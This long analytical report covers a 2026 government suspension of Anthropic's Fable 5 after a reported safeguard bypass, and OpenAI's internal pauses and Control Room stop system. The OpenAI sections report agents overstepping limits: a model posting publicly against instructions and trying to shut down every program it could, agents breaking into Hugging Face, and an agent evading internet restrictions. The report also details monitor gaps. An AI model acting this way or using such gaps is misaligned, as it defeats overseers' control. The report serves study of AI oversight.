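Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic released both on June 9. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards, but limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that people might be able to bypass the safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

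| When (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon takes its concerns to the government |
| June 12, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
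| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Accounts of the deadline differ. The company's source told Axios that the caller at 1 p.m. gave no details of the threat. Digital Today, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic was asked to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours and refused. Both accounts may be accurate, since officials had already tried and failed to persuade the company that morning. Users had no notice, because Anthropic announced the shutdown the same evening it carried it out.

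Anthropic might have kept control of the restart if it had withdrawn the models itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But Anthropic would have had to recall a new product because of a threat that officials had not explained in writing.

The export controls were in force for 18 days, from June 12 to June 30. Miller (2026) reported their end that evening in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the controls began. People who bought it directly from Anthropic went without it for about eighteen and a half days, since they lost access late in the evening on June 12 and Bove reported its return around midday on July 1.

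### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any country or to any "foreign person", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also applied to foreigners in the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

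In principle, then, Anthropic could have applied for licences and kept serving Americans. But the rule applied immediately, and internet addresses do not show a user's nationality, although they had been enough for OpenAI to block users in Italy in 2023.

API access made the problem harder because requests come from an operator's software, and Anthropic may know nothing about the person behind them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the controls could apply to foreign staff and contractors who used the models indirectly, through an internal tool or an autonomous agent. An operator would have had to know the nationality of everyone whose request might reach Fable 5.

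With identity checks already in place, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for confirmed Americans in its own products. It could also have kept serving operators that could vouch for all their users, such as a company with a small, vetted security team. The partial return of Mythos 5 was somewhat similar, since it began with organisations the government had approved.

Such checks would have had other drawbacks. Anthropic would have had to collect proof of nationality from a very large number of people before any rule required it, and foreign customers would still have lost the model. They might have waited longer to get it back, because American businesses that still had access would have had less reason to press the US government for a settlement.

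It was unclear whether the government had the power to impose the rule. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The report quoted an expert who believed the department had never used this power before. Other experts pointed out that people usually access AI models remotely, which the export rules do not control. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) notes that an executive order from earlier the same month had expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval of new models. Anthropic complied and negotiated. In July, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress.

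### Two accounts of the trigger

Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified some software vulnerabilities and demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

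Anthropic's comparison of the models is decent evidence that the Amazon researchers obtained nothing special. It is weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have obtained with more effort, because it covered only the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the technique had exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

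Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had received the report from Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response to it seemed far out of proportion. She thought the researchers had used the model the way people defending their own systems would. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

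The government's case rested more on the model's strength than on the particular bypass. An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, the comparison with GPT-5.5 is irrelevant because a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is stronger.

That argument has some force, but it would also justify a suspension after almost any bypass. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no developer could make a model immune to bypasses. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt essentially all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

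Lutnick's letter does not make clear what officials feared. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no reason for the restrictions and only cited laws that cover this kind of risk. He may have mostly repeated the wording of the law.

Distrust of Anthropic also contributed. The White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, when it learned that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had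 withdrawn its access without needing a threat. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable 5.

The two sides also disagreed about what the government had allowed before launch. Anthropic said officials had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had notified the government several times and heard no objection. If officials explicitly approved the release, the government reversed its own decision within three days, but if they merely raised no objection, they might not have looked closely at it.

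### What brought the models back

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but not what Anthropic had to fix. Three days into the suspension, one source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if nobody could make the models immune to bypasses, an "attitude fix" might be enough. Operators could hardly plan around that, but they got a better indication on June 27, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fable 5 might return the following week.

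Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because Anthropic could restore it to a short list of known American organisations. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, Lutnick's letter of June 26 cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments.

To bring back Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic says that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop a bypass that nobody had reported yet.

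The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, particularly in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that a small bypass would let through only those requests. Within days of the restart, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

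The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension, so the department apparently had experts who thought highly of the original safeguards. However, this relies on Anthropic's summary of their views, and the officials who judged the risk could still have considered strong safeguards too weak.

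Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that advance dangerous abilities, so that they can test both the models and their safeguards before release;
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes;
- to set up teams and reserve computing power for joint security research;
- to help write a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

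Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, and it described the list of promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell which promises led the government to restore access. Perez still considers the restart a useful template because the government restored access in steps and based on evidence. Laws about stopping AI mostly do not provide for this.

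### A scale for judging bypasses

The dispute showed that developers and officials had no shared standard for judging how serious a bypass was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores each bypass on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts |
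| Breadth | It works for a narrow target | It works for many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain and breadth, since weaker models could match it and it unlocked little. But officials could have agreed with those scores and still wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, because the proposal does not say what score should lead to a suspension. Anthropic promised only to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class, such as a bypass that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also did not explain how to combine the four scores, or who would decide if a developer and a government disagreed.

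The capability score would also drop if a weaker model learned to do what the bypass allows, even though the bypass would still help an attacker as much as before. The lower score is useful for deciding whether a suspension would achieve anything, because attackers could use the weaker model instead, but it is a poor measure of how much harm they could do.

### What operators fell back on

Most customers fell back on an older Claude model, usually Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. Forrester judged in *Total Recall* that many organisations had tested Fable 5 but most had not yet meaningfully built it into their systems. Gartner (2026), another technology advisory firm, also thought the immediate damage was limited because the model had been available for only three days.

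Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a product set to adopt the newest model automatically might have been using Fable 5 without anyone having chosen it. The firm advised operators to search their software for every reference to the two models, including access through cloud companies. It also warned that rerouting requests to another model might breach promises to customers, rules on handling data, or requirements to test a system before use. A bank or hospital with a working fallback could therefore still need several days to approve it.

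Advisers urged companies to go further and keep another supplier ready. Gartner's *First Take* (2026) called reliance on a single model "a fatal liability". That conclusion is dramatic, given that Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.8, covered most needs during the suspension. But if the government had stopped all of Anthropic's models, only operators with a second supplier would have had a working fallback.

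Many businesses may already have had a contract with another AI supplier. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* (2026) cites a survey by a16z, a venture capital firm, in which 81 per cent of enterprises used three or more families of models. The article's text says the share rose from 13 per cent the year before, but its chart caption says it rose by 13 per cent. The article came out while Fable 5 was still offline, so the survey probably describes what companies used before the suspension. It is not known how many signed another contract because of the suspension.

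### Where the usage went

The fastest data on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach models from many companies through one account. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an informal blog post, used OpenRouter's records to compare companies' weekly shares of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of June. GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose to 6.7 per cent. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

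Its own figures suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in that last week, down from just under 6 trillion in release week but over a fifth more than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Other companies also lost share without any suspension. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, lost 4.3 percentage points over the same two weeks, while Anthropic lost 3.1.

The timing of GLM's rise also suggests another cause. On the weekend after the shutdown and the following Monday, traffic to GLM was below its early-June average. It jumped on June 16, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model priced, according to the post, at a tenth of Fable 5's price. Developers seem to have moved because the new model was attractive. Some may have been more willing to try it because Fable 5 was gone, but the traffic data don't distinguish between the two reasons.

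OpenRouter's customers can change models with little effort, so they are not typical of businesses. Ramp, a US payments company with a more typical group of customers, tracks which of those businesses pay AI developers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5 per cent paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June, and 39.7 per cent paid OpenAI, up 0.23 points. These shares count any payment, so a company that moved most of its work elsewhere but kept one Claude subscription would still appear as a customer.

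Card payments hint that Anthropic temporarily lost some spending to OpenAI. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic "retook the lead from OpenAI" in July, so OpenAI must have led in June. Some spending may have moved to OpenAI while Fable 5 was offline and then returned, but the figures cover whole months, so OpenAI's lead could also have begun before June 12. The two companies together took about 97.5 per cent of this spending in June and 97.8 per cent in July, so Slash's customers can have moved very little of it to Chinese or European suppliers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* likewise found no visible effect of Chinese models on how many businesses used OpenAI or Anthropic.

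### Demand for Fable 5 after its return

Businesses were slow to adopt Fable 5 once it came back. In its first month, it accounted for 6 per cent of the tokens Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, accounted for 25 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reported that Fable 5's share of spending had stalled at about 11 per cent by late August.

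Fear of another suspension could explain this, but there are more obvious reasons. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and cheaper models could do most of the work businesses needed. Subscribers could use Fable 5 within their plans for only a short time before they had to buy credits. The new classifier also sent some coding tasks to Opus 4.8, which customers could have chosen in the first place.

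In *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (Hammond, 2026), analysts and investors told the Financial Times that worries about access had receded since July 1 and mattered less than price and performance. The article also cites Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, who blamed data retention rules imposed by the Trump administration. But on June 12, before any agreement on the restart, Anthropic had described the 30-day retention of customers' data as its own policy. If this is the rule that put customers off, it would have done so even without a suspension.

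The alternatives customers chose were mostly other Claude models. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to Ramp figures reproduced by Willison (2026). Opus 5, a cheaper model released in late July, overtook Fable 5 within a month. These choices suggest that customers were not afraid to depend on Anthropic, though they may still have feared that the government would suspend the most powerful model again but not the smaller ones.

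### Why revenue cannot settle the question

Anthropic told shareholders that its annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May. An annualised figure is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which would mean about $5.4 billion in July and $3.9 billion in May. Hammond reports that growth weakened in June, largely because of the government's restrictions, and then rebounded.

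A company losing many customers would be unlikely to grow that fast. But smaller losses could be invisible in the totals, since new customers and heavier use by existing ones would offset them. The two figures also exclude June, when any damage should have been greatest. Nobody can observe how much Anthropic would have earned if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. The most optimistic investors had expected more than $80 billion, but the suspension was only one of several reasons they might have been wrong.

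Fable 5 was also too small a part of the business to affect the total much. If its share of all sales matched its 11 per cent share among Ramp's customers, it brought in about $7 billion of the $65 billion. Revenue from the other models would still have grown by $11 billion since May. Anthropic could therefore have lost many customers who wanted Fable 5 and reported almost the same result.

Falling prices further complicate the comparison, because a customer can spend less without using less. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put the average price that businesses paid for a million tokens at 41 per cent below its March peak. A better test would follow the businesses that used Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12 and compare their later spending with that of similar businesses that had never tried it.

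Investors showed no sign of rushing to sell their stakes in Anthropic. The company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public before the suspension, when its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion. In late August, investors expected the sale to value it at $2 trillion or more. That was a forecast by people with money at stake, not a market price, but it suggests that the June order did not reduce their confidence.

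### Foreign customers

Foreign customers had more reason to worry than American ones, because Lutnick's order targeted them. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, only foreign customers would have lost Fable 5. A future order could cut them off while their American competitors kept access.

European politicians responded quickly. Semafor's *US' Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* described leaders uniting behind calls for Europe to build its own frontier models. The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) explains that on July 7 the Commission published an action plan acknowledging that companies outside the EU develop most of the strongest AI, and that opaque decisions often determine who can use it.

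Researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argued that Europe should develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The threats matter because Anthropic cannot promise by contract to disobey its own government.

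A European model would protect customers from an order like Lutnick's only if it were good enough to use. Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, said the French developer Mistral had fallen far behind and Europe lacked large data centres and the electricity to run them. Matthias Hein, of the University of Tübingen, wanted several European suppliers because companies might stop publishing open-weight models. Customers who depended on one European company could still lose access if that company failed or its government intervened.

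Mistral used the episode to argue for European AI. Its co-founder Arthur Mensch complained that nobody had asked Europeans before cutting off or restoring Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* (2026). Mensch stood to gain from investment in European AI. The article also cites an estimate that European independence in AI would cost €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the EU's own upper figure. That estimate comes from a trade body made up mainly of US companies, so it has the opposite bias.

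Political demand for non-US models clearly grew, but there is little evidence that European businesses acted on the warning. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, said in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most still put productivity and performance ahead of independence. The article mentions deals that the French company Thales and the Spanish company Telefónica signed with Google Cloud in May, before the suspension. Like the American data, the European reports contain no count of cancelled contracts, and there is no evidence that customers moved to non-US models.

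### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the obvious company to gain from Fable 5's absence, but it could not offer its newest model to the public either. The government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. Perez, citing the Guardian, dates the wider release to July 9, eight days after Fable 5 returned. *Fable's return and fallout* describes a government-mandated preview, but according to Perez, the delay was based on voluntary agreements under which officials test new models, so OpenAI had more freedom to refuse than Anthropic did.

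OpenAI could still sell GPT-5.5 throughout June, and its apparent lead in Slash's data suggests that it may have won some business as a result. Its larger gains came later. Hammond reports that by late August its annualised revenue had grown 35 per cent since the start of July, to more than $40 billion, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6. Customers could also buy Fable 5 for almost all of that period, so OpenAI's later gain seems to have come from offering a good, cheaper model rather than from its rival's suspension.

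The delay limited how much ground Anthropic could lose to OpenAI during the suspension. This happened without any agreement between the companies, because the same government was restraining both. An unnamed person told Axios that the order to Anthropic was in effect a licensing regime, since no company would now want to defy the White House. If so, OpenAI complied partly because of what had just happened to Anthropic.

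The government had no such influence over the Chinese company Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 17, while Fable 5 was offline and before GPT-5.6 was on general sale. American developers could download GLM-5.2 that week, when the best American model was unavailable to them.

Amazon's role raises a different problem for competition, because a company could benefit from reporting a fault in a competitor's model. Officials still need to hear about dangerous faults, and a cloud company that serves governments and businesses is well placed to find them. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown, so commercial rivalry is not an obvious motive in its case. Axios did not name the other five companies that called.

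## How OpenAI stopped its own models in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI suspended a model that its own staff were using, and later twice paused training of its most capable models. It made these decisions itself, and customers kept the products they already had, so nobody outside the company had an immediate reason to leave. OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of how long it took to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the model. In November it announced Control Room, a system that it says can stop a research job within 35 seconds.

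### The long-running model

OpenAI built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and around May it announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company allowed limited, monitored use of the model internally, and the model soon behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, explains that previous models usually gave up when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying.

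Suspending a model cannot undo what it has already made public. In one test, OpenAI told its model to post its results only in Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the task's written rules called for a public submission, and the model made one despite restrictions meant to prevent it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. A Claude model later built on it too.

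OpenAI's controls also judged the model's actions one at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take a series of steps that each look harmless but together lead to something its user would never have approved. OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- it turned the failures it had seen into new tests;
- it trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, which its models had been bad at;
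- it added a monitor that reviews the whole session, and can pause it and alert the user;
- it gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test was inexact because the model did not always repeat what it had done before. The severity ratings are also open to argument, because in one missed case the model tried to shut down every program it had permission to shut down, and nothing happened because the command timed out.

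OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the July announcement, and it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. It did not say how long the pause had lasted. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, praised the company for taking the model offline while it built new safeguards.

This suspension was probably less disruptive than withdrawing a public model. The users were employees, who could presumably go back to earlier models, and no customer had built a product on the suspended one. After the restart, the monitor could pause one suspicious session without taking the model away from everyone, and the employee could resume the session after deciding that the alarm was false. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but it leaves the decision to resume with someone who wants the work finished.

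### The August pause

During an internal test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused inference (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume.

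Stopping inference can also stop training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and receives rewards for the good ones, so training requires inference throughout.

On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes this level as the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Many Astra jobs also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and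 it moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Customers therefore kept everything they were using, but might have to wait longer for a future model.

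OpenAI also described a rule for stopping suspicious activity. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, they were expected to pause the activity, even without proof that anything had gone wrong.

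OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used for the inference it monitored, and said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not do the same. Days earlier it had pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards remained effective. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's decision. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought the effort looked genuine but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

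OpenAI's leaders felt some of that pressure. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Mia Glaese, its head of research, said the company was committed to higher safety standards even when they slowed its internal work, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reported. It would be hard to tell from sales whether a rival gained from the pause, because it lasted two weeks and affected models that nobody could buy yet.

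### The September run

On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically. When it did not, there was confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

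The August rule required teams to pause a run within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert unless they could establish that the alert was a false alarm. The teams took about five times that long to pause this run, but it is not clear that the alert had the highest priority, so the rule may not have applied.

OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Its monitoring had rated some of them as less severe than the company expected. It sometimes classified an agent as having failed to reach a service when the agent had reached it but hadn't obtained the information it wanted.

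OpenAI had approved the training run based on a safety case, a written argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, OpenAI had reason to doubt the safety of other jobs too. It paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models.

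OpenAI decided that it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised this behaviour. According to Mediafax, OpenAI planned to start a new training run with additional alignment measures and tests.

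OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference for its frontier models on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, counting from September 20. OpenAI wrote in its September report that it first stopped the affected run and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so some work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

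Before the restart, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems and fixed those they found. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had made such testing part of the safety cases for frontier training. The models would also train with a stored copy of the web and no live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that this restriction would remain until the company considered its safeguards adequate.

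OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. It announced the restart on October 23, three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

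### How Control Room works

OpenAI announced Control Room on November 9. It gives each research job an identifier and uses it to decide whether the job may keep receiving output from a model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code asks Control Room for an identifier and links the job to an approved safety case.
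2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. Whenever the job needs output, it sends the identifier with its request to the inference engine, the system that runs the model.
4. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, then produces the output.
5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room a stop order. Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
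6. At the next check, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the check in the inference layer, the part of the system that handles requests to models, which is more centralised and uniform than the code of each research job. This lets OpenAI enforce a stop on every research job without relying on the job's own code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that many researchers write that code and often change it. If the check were in the job code, OpenAI would have to make sure that every version still contained a working check.

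The job's code may keep running after a stop order, but the job cannot get more output from any model through the controlled system. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, one order covers all the models and engines that use the same identifier. Anything the code had already started might still need a separate shutdown, which is one reason OpenAI also needs to limit what its research systems can reach.

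The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching, in which the engine saves a permission from Control Room and reuses it for a short time instead of checking every request. A hypothetical job sending 100 requests a second would need 3,500 checks in 35 seconds without caching, but only one if the engine reused the permission for that long. However, if a stop order arrived just after the permission was saved, the job could have another 3,500 requests answered before the next check. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

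Control Room is designed to fail closed, so engines refuse all requests if the service stops working. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the safeguard by disabling Control Room. The Insider reported that the feature was already active for research on frontier models and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

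However, a fault in Control Room could halt a lot of harmless research. OpenAI can accept that risk more easily in its laboratories than in a public service. If a hospital or bank depended on a model, an automatic shutdown caused by a faulty permission service might do more damage than the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

Control Room covers only OpenAI's internal research. The systems that serve models to customers are more centralised, and the company says they already have their own way to take a model down, so the 35-second limit does not show how quickly OpenAI could suspend a released model. The figure also comes from OpenAI itself. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results, and has not said how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

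### Detection, decision and enforcement

The time it takes to stop a model has three parts. Detection lasts from the start of the behaviour until an alert, decision from the alert until a stop order, and enforcement from the order until the model produces no more output. The 35 seconds cover only enforcement.

In September, that last delay mattered little. Detection took about 15 minutes. A person began the review three minutes after the alert, and the run continued for roughly 150 minutes after that. The table below counts all 153 minutes after the alert as decision time, although staff may have spent some of them stopping the run by hand.

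| Hypothetical stop | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September's decision time, 35-second enforcement | 15 min | 153 min | 35 s | 168 min 35 s |
| September's decision time, instant enforcement | 15 min | 153 min | 0 | 168 min |
| Decision within 30 minutes of the start of the review | 15 min | 33 min | 35 s | 48 min 35 s |
| Monitor orders the stop immediately | 15 min | 0 | 35 s | 15 min 35 s |

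Eliminating the 35 seconds of enforcement would have shortened the total by about a third of one per cent, while keeping to a 30-minute limit for the decision would have saved two hours.

Control Room could still have helped in September. NDTV points out that Control Room does not rely on the research job to obey a shutdown instruction, so it might have prevented the failed automatic stop and the confusion that followed. If a monitor had sent the order itself, nobody would have had to make a decision first. The Insider reports that the monitors that run alongside frontier training can send such orders. It is not clear which alerts would trigger an automatic stop and which would wait for a person.

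Accurate detection matters more when stops are automatic. OpenAI's monitoring starts with quick classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the model's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines anything the reviewer flags. Frontier training runs skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

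The reviewer checks frontier runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. A long turn can therefore delay detection, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. With that interval, and if the August targets still apply, a stop could take about an hour and a half even if everyone keeps to the rules: 30 minutes until the next check, 30 to issue the alert, 30 to decide and 35 seconds to enforce.

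When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident with its new monitors running, they raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had not run these monitors during the original tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) cautions that this was the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. The September detection is better evidence because it happened during a live run, but OpenAI later found cases that its monitors had underrated, so it cannot count on such a quick alert every time.

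### Whether easier stops encourage riskier work

Being able to stop one job without halting a whole research cluster should make staff more willing to act on an uncertain alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting a real breach continue does 100 units of harm, stopping one job does 1, and halting the cluster does 50. Staff should stop the job whenever they think the chance of a real breach is above 1 per cent. If they could stop it only by halting the cluster, they would have reason to wait until the chance was above 50 per cent.

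A narrow stop also delays the company less relative to its rivals. Halting one experiment for an afternoon might hardly affect the next release, whereas an 11-day pause in frontier training could delay several models. A developer facing only a narrow stop therefore has less reason to ignore warnings in order to keep up with a competitor.

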